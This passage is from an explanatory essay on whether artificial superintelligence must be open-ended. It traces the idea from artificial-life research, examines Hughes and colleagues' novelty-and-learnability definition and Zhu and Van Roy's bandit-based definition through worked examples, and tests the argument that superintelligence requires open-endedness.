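# Does superintelligence require open-endedness? The arguments and the evidence from language models

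## What is an open-ended task, and where did the claim come from?

In AI research, open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things with no fixed end point. Biological evolution is the usual example. Over several billion years it has produced bacteria, trees, birds and people, and it shows no sign of stopping. Some AI researchers believe that a machine would need the same capacity to become superintelligent, and a few have said something similar about general intelligence. If they are right, a system that could answer every question people asked it would still not be superintelligent if it lacked this capacity.

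The claim is easy to misread, because people also call an essay question "open-ended", or a vague instruction from a manager.

### What "open-ended" can mean

Suppose someone asks a cook to rewrite a recipe for four so that it serves ten. This is a posed problem, which means that somebody else has stated it in advance and there is a known way to check the answer. Posed problems can be extremely hard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI results a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer. Proving it was also a posed problem, because people had already stated the conjecture and the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

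Cooking dinner for six friends is an open-answer task. The goal is clear, but many menus would meet it, and sensible guests may disagree about which is best. Writing a story and proposing a research idea are also open-answer tasks.

An example of an open-goal task is giving the cook the kitchen for a month with no instruction except to do something worthwhile. The cook has to decide what to pursue, such as a better sourdough or a stall at the market, and when it is done. Nobody has supplied a standard for judging the month, so an outsider may struggle to tell whether the cook spent it well.

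A cuisine develops through an open-ended process. No one planned its current form or expects it to be finished. Cooks salt vegetables to get through the winter, later cooks find that the brine is a good seasoning, and others build dishes around it. The salted vegetables are a stepping stone, meaning an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it.

These things can occur separately. A cuisine can develop although every cook is only trying to make dinner, and most of evolution happened without any organism trying to invent anything. A cook with a free month may make the same soup every day. A program that prints ten thousand different, good menus has shown variety on an open-answer task, but not that it would ever invent a new way of cooking. In much of the dispute about superintelligence, people use evidence from one of these settings to settle a question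 about another.

### AGI, ASI and how developers train models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) have no agreed definitions, so a claim about what ASI requires depends on the definition used. The most common starting point is the scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Roughly, an AGI is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for performance. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system exceeds all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024)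 uses a version of the scheme in which a system must be both superhuman and general to count as ASI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish count as superhuman but narrow.

Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level. (That level compares systems with skilled adults, a somewhat higher bar than all adults, but the difference seems to matter little.) They set a much higher bar for ASI than Morris and colleagues do. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts, not just the best individual, on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than that, in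 perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify a date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle meet any standard by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem.

A system that beat every individual expert at everything but lost to large teams would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, but not under Genewein and colleagues'. The higher bar doesn't settle whether an ASI must choose problems for itself. A whole research field does choose many of its own problems over ten years, but the thought experiment gives the experts "a single problem or task".

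Most of the current argument is about foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data, much of it from the internet, and then adapt to many uses. Language models, which power chatbots, are the main example. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that earn more reward over time. This training needs a verifier to judge whether the result was good. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker, an experiment, a person or another model.

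The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes a commercial version of this. A data company hires a specialist in, say, cross-border leveraged buyouts (purchases of foreign companies with borrowed money). The specialist designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI laboratories buy such environments by the thousand. This effectively turns skilled work into something close to posed problems. It is much less clear how to do the same for an open-goal task, because writing down the criteria for success means choosing the goal for the agent.

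### From artificial life to a claim about superintelligence

Interest in open-endedness as a technical problem developed in artificial life, a field whose researchers study living systems by building imitations of them, often in software. They created small virtual worlds and filled them with creatures that could reproduce, mutate and compete. In Tierra, by Thomas Ray, and Avida, by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, the creatures were pieces of computer code. In other worlds, they had three-dimensional bodies and chased and fought each other. The builders usually had no specific problem to solve. They hoped that competition would push the creatures into increasingly intricate strategies, and that complexity and diversity would eventually grow rapidly, as they had on Earth.

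The results disappointed them. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed "activity statistics", a set of measurements of how open-ended such a world was. Geb, a world built by Alastair Channon, met the highest standard on these measurements. Yet Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) recall in *Open-endedness* that these systems were obviously nowhere near nature. Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else seemed to happen. Either the test was measuring the wrong thing or nobody had precisely defined what it should measure. Carlo Maley had stressed growing complexity in 1999, and Russell Standish stressed the production of novelty in 2003. By 2015 Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and Ofria were trying to make progress by listing what open-ended evolution is not.

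Stanley and colleagues wrote their article to bring the problem to a wider audience, and called it a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. They asked readers to think of evolution as a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature. Engineers' evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select candidate solutions to a problem, are feeble by comparison. They run for perhaps a couple of days, then converge on an answer or get stuck. Stanley and Lehman had already tried rewarding candidates for being different instead of for getting closer to a goal. They named this method novelty search and had some striking successes with simulated walking robots. Even so, Stanley and colleagues conceded that nobody had programmed anything close to nature's inventiveness.

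Stanley and colleagues gave two reasons for linking open-endedness with AI. Open-ended evolution produced the human intellect, as one product among many. And the process might be simpler to write down than its products, since a brain has trillions of connections while the rules of evolution may be fairly short. They therefore suggested that open-endedness "could even be a path to AI, or the path to AI". They also hoped it would lead to more than AI, including endless new architecture, music and car designs. The first reason shows only that an open-ended process can produce intelligence, not that the resulting intelligence must itself be open-ended, which is what later authors claimed about ASI. On that point, Stanley and colleagues remarked only in passing that the human brain seems to have an open-ended creativity of its own.

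In 2019 Jeff Clune, who had also worked on evolutionary algorithms, proposed a more definite route to AI, which he called "AI-generating algorithms". He thought most researchers were trying to discover the separate pieces of an intelligent machine by hand, hoping that somebody would later fit them together. He proposed instead to build a process that would produce general AI by itself. It would learn the network designs and the learning algorithms, and generate the training environments. Clune thought either approach might get there first, so he favored this route without claiming it was the only one.

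*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) first framed the claim as one of necessity. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying things to learn about them rather than for their likely immediate reward. Jiang and colleagues wanted to extend the idea to the search for training data itself. They argued that a model that learns from a fixed dataset or simulator can only become as general as that source allows. Their running example is a virtual assistant that books taxis, buys products and searches the web. If it were trained only once, on a static collection of conversations, it would soon fall behind changes in its users' world. To stay useful, it would have to keep looking for new tasks, ideally ones at the edge of its abilities.

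They call model A more general than model B, for some set of tasks, if A reaches an acceptable standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on those B already handles. An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense, and they conclude that one arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration drives it. This conclusion seems to follow partly from the definition, since a system that has to keep improving will presumably need new material to improve on. A system that became very capable and then stopped learning would not meet the definition, but it could still be an AGI by the standard of Morris and colleagues.

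Two years later, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a claim about ASI. All eight authors were at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Tim Rocktäschel, had also worked on the 2022 paper. They used Morris and colleagues' definition of ASI, a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and argued that any such system must be open-ended. Roughly, a system is open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer who can still learn from them. They judged that foundation models trained on fixed data were not open-ended, and expected the gains from scaling up such training to level off before ASI.

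Researchers had struggled to build artificial worlds that regularly produced things both new and interesting to people. A foundation model has learned something about what people find interesting from a vast amount of human writing, so it can propose variations and help pick out the promising ones. Hughes and colleagues were therefore still optimistic, and thought that perhaps only a few steps remained. They now regarded open-endedness as necessary for any superintelligence, whereas in 2017 it had been presented as a possible path to AI.

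### Who holds the claim in 2026

Several of the same people have since moved to new companies. Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, is the one most plainly built around open-endedness. The Next Web (2026) names eight founders, including Rocktäschel, Clune and Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce who leads the company. Recursive operated in secret until May 2026, when it launched publicly with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company promised the fastest path to superintelligence through AI that improves itself using "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to automate AI research first, then other sciences.

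"Fastest" is a weaker claim than "essential". A company can believe that open-ended algorithms are the quickest way to ASI without believing that every ASI must be open-ended, and investors need only the first belief. Recursive's first public results are impressive, but they don't test the stronger claim either, because they show success on posed problems. According to Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026), Recursive's automated research system set new records on three benchmarks, and in one case beat a leaderboard that people had been working on for two years. One of the benchmarks, the NanoGPT Speedrun, is a race to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time.

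In 2025, Kenneth Stanley began building an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, a company that wants AI to run the scientific method in automated laboratories. The team has nine members, including Joel Lehman, and can work on projects such as new mRNA medicines and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. In Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Stanley describes open-endedness as a search that branches out and "continues to produce interesting discoveries indefinitely", ideally more interesting ones the longer it runs. Lehman remembers that Uber and OpenAI, where both had worked before, treated this work as "an interesting side quest", while Stanley calls it "mission critical" for Lila, whose aim is scientific superintelligence.

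This is a company's profile of its own staff, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but one team member, Thomas Sheppard, is more cautious. He sees some "incremental or derivative creativity" in current systems and thinks that truly transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough. Lila Sciences' job advertisement, *Machine Learning Scientist, Open-Endedness (Level Flexible)*, makes a similar distinction, saying that the team's systems should go beyond solving the problems they are given and produce a continual chain of creative work.

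Other companies have similar ideas but don't clearly support the claim. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana AI sets out a plan for models that power an "AI Scientist", which then builds better models. The company uses the word "open-ended" for the jobs it wants its agents to do, as opposed to chatting, but such jobs need not be open-ended processes.

The claim also does not appear to be the settled view of Google DeepMind, where Hughes and colleagues made it. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues discussed four possible routes from AGI to ASI: more scaling, a change of paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They did not list open-ended search as a separate route, though it could play a part in any of the four.

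## How can open-endedness be defined precisely?

Whether superintelligence must be open-ended depends on what "open-ended" means, and researchers have not agreed on that. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still do not fully agree even on how to define open-ended evolution.

The argument about ASI relies mainly on the definition that Hughes and colleagues gave in 2024. Other researchers have since applied it to a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners (*ROTATE*, 2025) and used it in an analysis of risks (*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, 2025). The definition can be written in two lines of symbols, but it has some odd consequences.

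### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory that publishes a series of papers, which a student at another laboratory reads in order. The laboratory is the system, the papers are its artifacts and the student is the observer. After reading the first t papers, the student has some model of what the laboratory does and can use it to predict any later paper T. When paper T comes out, a loss measures how wrong the prediction was.

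L(t, T) is the average loss on artifact T of an observer who has seen only the first t artifacts. For example, L(5, 20) is how badly the student would predict the twentieth paper, on average, after reading the first five. The average is over chance, as if we took the mean loss across many identical copies of the laboratory in which random events turned out differently.

A system displays novelty for this observer if:

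For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

Suppose the student stops reading after five papers. For any later paper, the laboratory will eventually publish another that the student would find even harder to predict. For example, a student who knew only Newtonian mechanics would struggle to predict Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, do worse with quantum mechanics, and do worse still with modern particle physics.

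The system is learnable if:

For every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Reading more of the papers always improves a student's predictions of later ones. A student who has read ten will predict the twentieth better than one who has read five.

Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if and only if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. They wanted to make precise a remark by the artificial life researcher Lisa Soros that an open-ended system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

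Taken literally, learnability is very demanding, because one misleading paper would disqualify the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues recognize this and suggest a looser version, in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to raise the loss. Novelty is less demanding than it looks, because it allows any number of easy papers and lets the loss rise by smaller and smaller amounts. A loss that went 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2, would still qualify.

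They also give a definition in terms of compression, which they conjecture is equivalent under suitable conditions. The observer describes each artifact in as few bits as possible, using any patterns it has found in the history. The artifacts are novel if later ones need longer descriptions, and learnable if a longer history shortens the description of any given artifact.

### Two televisions

Any definition based on novelty alone would count random noise as open-ended, because no two frames of television static are the same. Hughes and colleagues use this case to show why a system must meet their conditions at the same time.

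The observer doesn't know at first how the television behaves, but eventually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. Its predictions can't improve after that, and frame 2,000 is exactly as hard to predict as frame 1,000. A single frame may contain a surprising pattern, but the average loss doesn't rise, so the television doesn't meet the novelty condition. A similar argument rules out a foundation model with fixed training data, because an observer who had fully modeled the data would no longer be surprised.

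Now suppose that somebody with a remote control keeps switching the television to another channel, each with its own arbitrary random distribution of images. The observer may experience novelty after every switch. But the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't improve the predictions and learnability fails. (Novelty seems doubtful here too. If every channel comes from the same pool, a viewer has no reason to expect the hundredth switch to be more surprising than the next one. The television fails either way.)

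### The observer and the time horizon

A system can be open-ended for one observer but not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs surprising but could never grasp the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand every design and find none of them new. A human student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by the designs and learn from them, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

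The observer also has a loss, which determines which features of an artifact matter. The student in the earlier example ignores a paper's font and studies its method. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, invent a more exciting line of research and attribute it to the laboratory.

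Memory also matters. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles from easy to difficult may find them novel and learnable for a long time, but will eventually start to forget. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, not easier, so learnability fails. With a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would eventually understand every article, and novelty would fail instead.

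Since nobody can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended if the conditions hold for artifacts before τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. They estimate a horizon of about one month of training for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns games in a simulated world. The finite definition doesn't quite work if read literally, because the last artifact before the horizon has no later one to exceed it, but the intention is clear enough. The horizon makes a large difference to the claim about ASI, because a system that surprises people for a month and one that does so for a thousand years are both finitely open-ended.

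Hughes and colleagues argue that once we choose an observer, whether a system is open-ended is a factual question rather than a matter of taste, and experiments could address it. Researchers could ask people to judge how new and how learnable the artifacts are, have a language model judge them, or train a separate program to predict the artifacts as they arrive. For most purposes, Hughes and colleagues regard humans as the most important observers, because people want discoveries that are valuable to people. This is a problem if an ASI's work becomes too advanced for humans to follow.

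### Why AlphaGo counts

Hughes and colleagues treat AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a model case of an open-ended system. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that it learned during training. Expert players find these policies novel because the program wins with moves that a professional would be unlikely to play. Players can also learn from the policies, and Hughes and colleagues cite research by Shin and others as evidence that people improve by studying the program's play. Yet further training yields policies that beat even a person who has studied the earlier ones.

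Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer here. An oracle that already knew a perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in the policies of AlphaZero, a successor program, if it judged each one by its win rate against that strategy. An average player would find the policies novel early in training but would at some point stop learning from them, because their play had become too strange to imitate.

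AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but can't do anything else, such as combine ideas from distant fields. Hughes and colleagues point out that this narrowness is partly why it works, since the rules of the game keep the search manageable. Open-endedness also doesn't guarantee that a system has explored its subject thoroughly. Other researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

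Go also has a finite number of positions, so a program that kept getting better would eventually run out of improvements. AlphaGo can presumably be open-ended only up to some horizon, though that horizon may be very distant for a human observer.

AlphaGo never chooses a goal. Its designers told it to win at Go, and the rules determine who has won. If it still counts as open-ended, an ASI could meet the definition by working on goals that people set, as long as they kept finding its solutions surprising and learning from them. Critics who object that a superintelligence could simply solve the problems it was given may therefore be disputing a stronger claim than the definition supports.

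### A test case: the growing string of coin flips

Static fails the definition because each frame replaces the last. Suppose instead that a machine flips a fair coin at every step, adds the result to the end of a string, and emits the whole string. The first artifact might be H, the second HT and the third HTT. This example is invented, and Hughes and colleagues do not discuss it.

Let the observer know how the machine works and measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. After t artifacts the observer knows the first t letters of every later string, and nothing about the rest. The loss on artifact T is therefore T − t bits. For example:

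| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 10 | Loss on artifact 11 | Loss on artifact 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits |
| 6 | 4 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits |
| 9 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The loss rises along each row, so the strings are novel, and falls down each column, so they are learnable. Both patterns continue forever and satisfy even the strict form of the two conditions. The compression version gives the same result, because describing the new part of the string also takes T − t binary digits. The definition therefore counts this machine as infinitely open-ended, even though it only records coin flips.

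Hughes and colleagues explain the open-endedness of POET in a similar way. POET is a program that evolves simulated environments along with agents that learn to cope with them. Random mutation supplies the novelty, and because each mutation is small, an environment's ancestors are a good guide to its features. The coin machine also has random changes and inheritance, so it is hard to dismiss as a trick. POET seems to be doing something more worthwhile, and if so, the two conditions alone don't capture the difference.

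Hughes and colleagues would probably reply that the observer has chosen a poor loss, since hardly anyone wants to know the exact order of a million coin flips. In their account, the interesting features of an artifact are those the observer decides are useful to learn about, and the loss represents that decision.

The choice of loss can change whether a system counts as open-ended. Suppose the observer only wants to predict the share of heads in each string, with squared error as the loss. After ten flips, the typical error is about 8 percentage points for the string of 20 flips, 5 points for the string of 100 and less than 2 points for the string of 1,000, because random variations average out over more flips. Beyond the string of 20, later strings only become easier to predict, so the machine fails the novelty condition and is not open-ended under this loss.

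But if the observer wants to predict the number of heads instead of the share, the machine is open-ended again. After ten flips, the typical error is about 1.6 heads for the string of 20, 4.7 for the string of 100 and 16 for the string of 1,000. The error keeps rising as the strings get longer, and seeing more flips always reduces it. The number and the share of heads are almost the same information, and neither is obviously more sensible to care about.

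This defense gives up part of what the definition seemed to offer. Hughes and colleagues write that learnability guarantees that new information is meaningful and "interesting" to the observer. The coin machine shows that this is true only if the loss already reflects what is interesting. Most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the loss, and the definition doesn't help much with that. The observer also has to choose the loss in advance and can't change it after seeing the coin machine. A loss that represented everything people might find interesting would have to cover ideas that nobody has had yet.

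Using human judges avoids the need to write down such a loss, and is probably the best practical option. It also makes "ASI must be open-ended" a claim about what particular people would find surprising and worth learning.

### Separating structure from noise

Another possible repair is to subtract an estimate of the irreducible randomness from the loss, which Hughes and colleagues suggest may help in practice. This works for the coin machine. All T − t bits are pure chance at time t, so nothing remains after the subtraction and neither condition holds. But somebody has to distinguish noise from patterns that the observer hasn't found yet, which is difficult. The subtraction might also remove too much, since chance mutations are part of what makes evolution hard to predict.

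Researchers had looked for measures that ignore randomness well before 2024. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) defines open-ended evolution through three measures of complexity, all of which give a low score to random objects such as the coin string. It proves that a system whose complexity keeps growing stably in this sense must be undecidable, which means roughly that no general procedure could predict everything about its future states. No program can calculate such measures exactly in general, so they are hard to use in experiments.

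*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) accounts for the observer's limited computing power. It divides the information in data into a random part and a structural part. The structural part, called epiplexity, is the information in the model that gives such an observer the shortest description of the data. For the coin machine, that model is about one sentence long however many flips there have been, so a definition that required epiplexity to keep growing would exclude the machine.

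Requiring artifacts to build on each other would not rule out the coin strings, because each string extends the one before it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language model agents, rejects novelty as a sufficient test because of the noisy television, and also looks at whether agents extend and refine earlier artifacts. Two of its four measures of complexity are how poorly an artifact compresses and how much it surprises a language model, and random text would presumably score high on both.

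### Improvement instead of surprise

A different objection, from Zhu and Van Roy (2026) in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, is that an agent may keep producing novel and learnable behavior without getting better at anything. They therefore ask whether the agent can keep acquiring information that it needs to improve.

They work with bandits, which are simple learning problems named after slot machines. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, which depends on the action, on luck, and on some fixed facts about the environment that the agent doesn't know at the start. Call the unknown facts θ and the action A. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is:

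B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A that give an expected reward of at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the action reveals about the facts. For example, if a gambler chooses well because she knows the machines, her choice reveals something about them. B(ρ) is therefore the least that one must know about the environment, on average, to earn ρ.

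With eight slot machines, it takes three yes-or-no answers to identify the best one, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. So the bit-equivalent never exceeds 3 bits, whatever the machines pay, even if the agent learns much more. For example, if a machine always paid exactly the same amount, a single pull could reveal that amount to unlimited decimal places, which is an infinite quantity of information. But the extra decimals wouldn't help the agent choose.

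Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its expected reward, averaged over all steps so far, grow at least in proportion to time. An environment with eight machines doesn't qualify, and even one with infinitely many doesn't if their average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution. After T steps the agent has tried at most T machines, so the bit-equivalent is at most the logarithm of T, or about 10 bits after 1,000 steps and 20 after a million.

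Their example of an environment that does qualify is the "insatiable" bandit. The agent faces an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step it turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Turning on an unknown switch loses 1 on average, but about 16% of the switches have a positive value, and those are worth about 0.53 on average. An agent that has fully learned a switch will leave it on only if its value is positive, so each learned switch adds about 0.08 to the expected reward. Twelve add about 1, and 1,200 add about 100. Because the row never ends, the expected reward can keep growing without limit as the agent learns more switches.

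Every unit of expected reward also requires at least 2.9 bits of information about the switches (2 nats, in Zhu and Van Roy's units). The agent therefore can't get far by luck or a shortcut, and has to keep learning about the switches to earn more reward.

The agent also has to explore at a suitable pace. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent makes a random but plausible guess at the hidden values and acts as if it were true. Here any such guess makes infinitely many untested switches look good, so the agent would try to turn them all on. If it instead restricts itself forever to the first 100 switches, it can never need more than 100 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it starts with a few switches and steadily adds more on a suitable schedule. They concede that the method may be fragile in practice because the schedule has to be set by hand.

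This definition deals easily with the coin machine. If the reward doesn't depend on the flips, knowing them is useless and the bit-equivalent is zero. It also seems to reverse the verdict on AlphaGo. If one treats each complete strategy for Go as an action, the number of actions is enormous but finite, so the bit-equivalent has a ceiling and the game is not an open-ended environment. (This stretches the definition somewhat, because it applies only to bandits, where actions don't change the situation the agent faces next. Zhu and Van Roy name this as a main limitation.)

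However, the insatiable bandit is hardly more interesting than the coin machine. Learning one switch reveals nothing about the value of the next, so there are no stepping stones, and nobody would call the ten-thousandth switch a discovery. Endless improvement can also be worth little. In a variant that Zhu and Van Roy also prove to be open-ended, the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The agent keeps getting closer to 1, and each further step needs more information, even though the remaining gains soon become tiny.

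The definition also takes the reward as given. That may be fine for a posed problem, but an agent with an open-goal task has no reward until it decides what is worth doing. Hughes and colleagues use the loss to determine what is valuable, and Zhu and Van Roy use the reward. Neither definition explains how a system could recognize for itself that something new was valuable, which is the ability many people have in mind when they call human science open-ended.

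### Other definitions, and a doubt about measurement

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) had proposed a simpler condition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. They acknowledge that a naive observer would consider a program open-ended if it kept setting itself the goal of counting to a larger number. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes this case because anyone who understands counting can predict every future number. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either choosing more demanding observers or requiring the process to invent new kinds of goals as well as new goals, though they note that the new kinds could also be trivial.

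They say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't imply any improvement in the agent's performance, which Zhu and Van Roy later tried to address. They also explain that an infinite horizon is hard to test because the test would never end. A practical alternative is to record how often an agent reaches new goals and extrapolate the curve. If the total number of goals reached levels off, the agent is not open-ended, but the evidence is much weaker if the total is still rising when the experiment stops, because it might level off later.

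Sigaud and colleagues also found a 1969 argument that resembles the claim about superintelligence. A. V. Reader argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks, so a machine could keep up with them only "by also being open-ended". Reader mainly meant that the machine must be able to learn, which is a weaker requirement than making discoveries endlessly.

One can also describe the mechanism instead of the output. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary process must meet:

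1. Individuals must pass some nontrivial test, the "minimal criterion", before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to build and maintain working reproductive organs or their equivalent.
2. New individuals must create new ways to pass the test. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world, because no designer could foresee opportunities that don't exist yet.
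4. Nothing in the way the world represents individuals may limit how large and complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley built an artificial world called Chromaria, in which creatures could reproduce only after finding a place that matched their colors. Evolution there stagnated when one of the four conditions was missing. This is some evidence that the condition matters, but it comes from one small world, and they left open whether the four conditions together are enough.

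The coin machine has no individuals and no test for them to pass, so it is not a candidate. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their learnability requirement generalizes the minimal criterion. The comparison seems loose, since the coin strings are perfectly learnable without any criterion. The four conditions concern only evolution, though, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to a language model or a research laboratory.

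Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that open-endedness is worth trying to quantify. They argue that any measure depends on some model of what the system does, and that an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. For example, a biologist who had measured early life by the variety of its single cells would have had no way to record the first nervous system. Stepney and Hickinbotham would rather study the mechanisms that produce innovations, and devise new measures as the innovations appear.

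Hughes and colleagues disagree, and think measurement is both possible and important. Their definition answers part of the objection, because the observer's model can change with every new artifact. But the loss has to stay the same. If the system that designs aircraft began to invent rules for air traffic control, a loss that compared wing shapes would not measure this. A human judge would probably notice the change, but only by changing the standard partway through.

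## Why might superintelligence need open-endedness by its nature?

Hughes and colleagues make their central argument in two sentences. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. An ASI outdoes humans by definition, so it must be open-ended too. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. An ASI does a wide range of tasks better than any human.
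2. Making discoveries is one of those tasks.
3. A system that keeps making discoveries is open-ended.
4. Therefore, an ASI must be open-ended.

Nothing here concerns data, algorithms or computing power. If the argument works, it works for any ASI, however people build it.

### Testing the steps

"A wide range" of tasks need not include discovery. A system could outdo everyone at law, medicine, translation and chess without finding out anything new. Discovery is included if an ASI has to be better at virtually all tasks, as Genewein and colleagues require. Even without that stricter definition, most people would probably hesitate to call a machine superintelligent if it couldn't do research, so it seems fairly safe to assume that superintelligence requires discovery.

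The comparison with humans is a bigger problem for the argument. Morris and colleagues compare an ASI with individual people, and no individual makes discoveries without end. Charles Darwin made them for about fifty years, and an ASI could surpass him by making a better set of discoveries in one year and then making no more. Societies have kept making discoveries for centuries because students take over from their teachers. Genewein and colleagues do compare an ASI with large groups, but their groups work on a single problem for ten years. Under either definition, an ASI has to outdo only a finite amount of discovery, so the most that follows is open-endedness up to some time horizon.

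A system that keeps making discoveries isn't necessarily open-ended, at least by Hughes and colleagues' formal definition. For example, a system might prove one famous conjecture every week, each in a different field. If next year's proofs are no harder to foresee than next week's, the observer's loss doesn't rise, and the system fails the novelty condition, as television static does.

Learnability can also fail, if the discoveries become too difficult for people to follow. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an ASI with a better memory than ours might still judge itself to be open-ended after humans had stopped judging it so. Once no human could follow its work, the system would no longer be open-ended to human observers, but it would be no less intelligent and so would still be an ASI. The conclusion that an ASI must be open-ended is therefore false if the observers have to be human.

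Finally, ASI is defined by what a system can do and open-endedness by what it actually produces, so a system could be an ASI without being open-ended. For example, an ASI that only converted recipes would not produce anything surprising.

The formal definition of open-endedness depends only on the artifacts a system produces, so any method that produced the right ones would count. This weakens the objection that machines need not make discoveries the way humans do.

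A more careful conclusion is that an ASI must be able to make better discoveries than the humans it has to outperform, and to keep making them for at least as long as those humans do. This is very plausible, but mainly because a demanding definition of ASI already requires it.

### Four meanings of "essential"

When Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness "essential" for ASI, the word could mean at least four things:

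- A system that couldn't keep making discoveries wouldn't count as an ASI.
- Developers can't build an ASI without an open-ended process.
- An open-ended process is the fastest way to build an ASI.
- People couldn't recognize an ASI without giving it open-ended tasks.

The argument from the definition supports the claim about what counts as an ASI much better than it supports the others. But that claim is the least useful to anyone who wants to train an ASI, because the definition specifies what the finished system should be able to do, not how to build it. Similarly, the winner of a marathon is by definition the runner who covers 42 kilometers fastest, but a coach can't derive a training plan from that, and few runners prepare by racing a marathon every day.

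Hughes and colleagues also make a claim about how to build superintelligence. They place open-endedness on the "critical path towards ASI" and expect that a system will eventually have to create, refute and refine its own explanations by interacting with a source of evidence. This claim requires a further premise, that training on fixed data will stop producing improvements before a system reaches superintelligence. That premise is about how learning works, so no definition of superintelligence can establish it.

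A training process and the system it produces can differ in whether they are open-ended, just as evolution differs from the organisms it produced. A system might keep making discoveries for years after its training ends.

Genewein and colleagues ask whether more computing power alone could turn an AGI into an ASI. In theory it could, because a suitable open-ended search would keep finding better predictions and plans as its computing power grew. In practice, they think a naive search would need an unworkable amount of computing power, and that individual systems would also need better designs. However, they leave open the possibility that developers could run millions of copies of a human-level AI, and that the group might become superhuman even if no single copy did. If that worked, developers wouldn't need an open-ended training process, although the group's research might well be open-ended.

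The claim about speed, which Recursive makes for its own approach, requires a comparison between methods.

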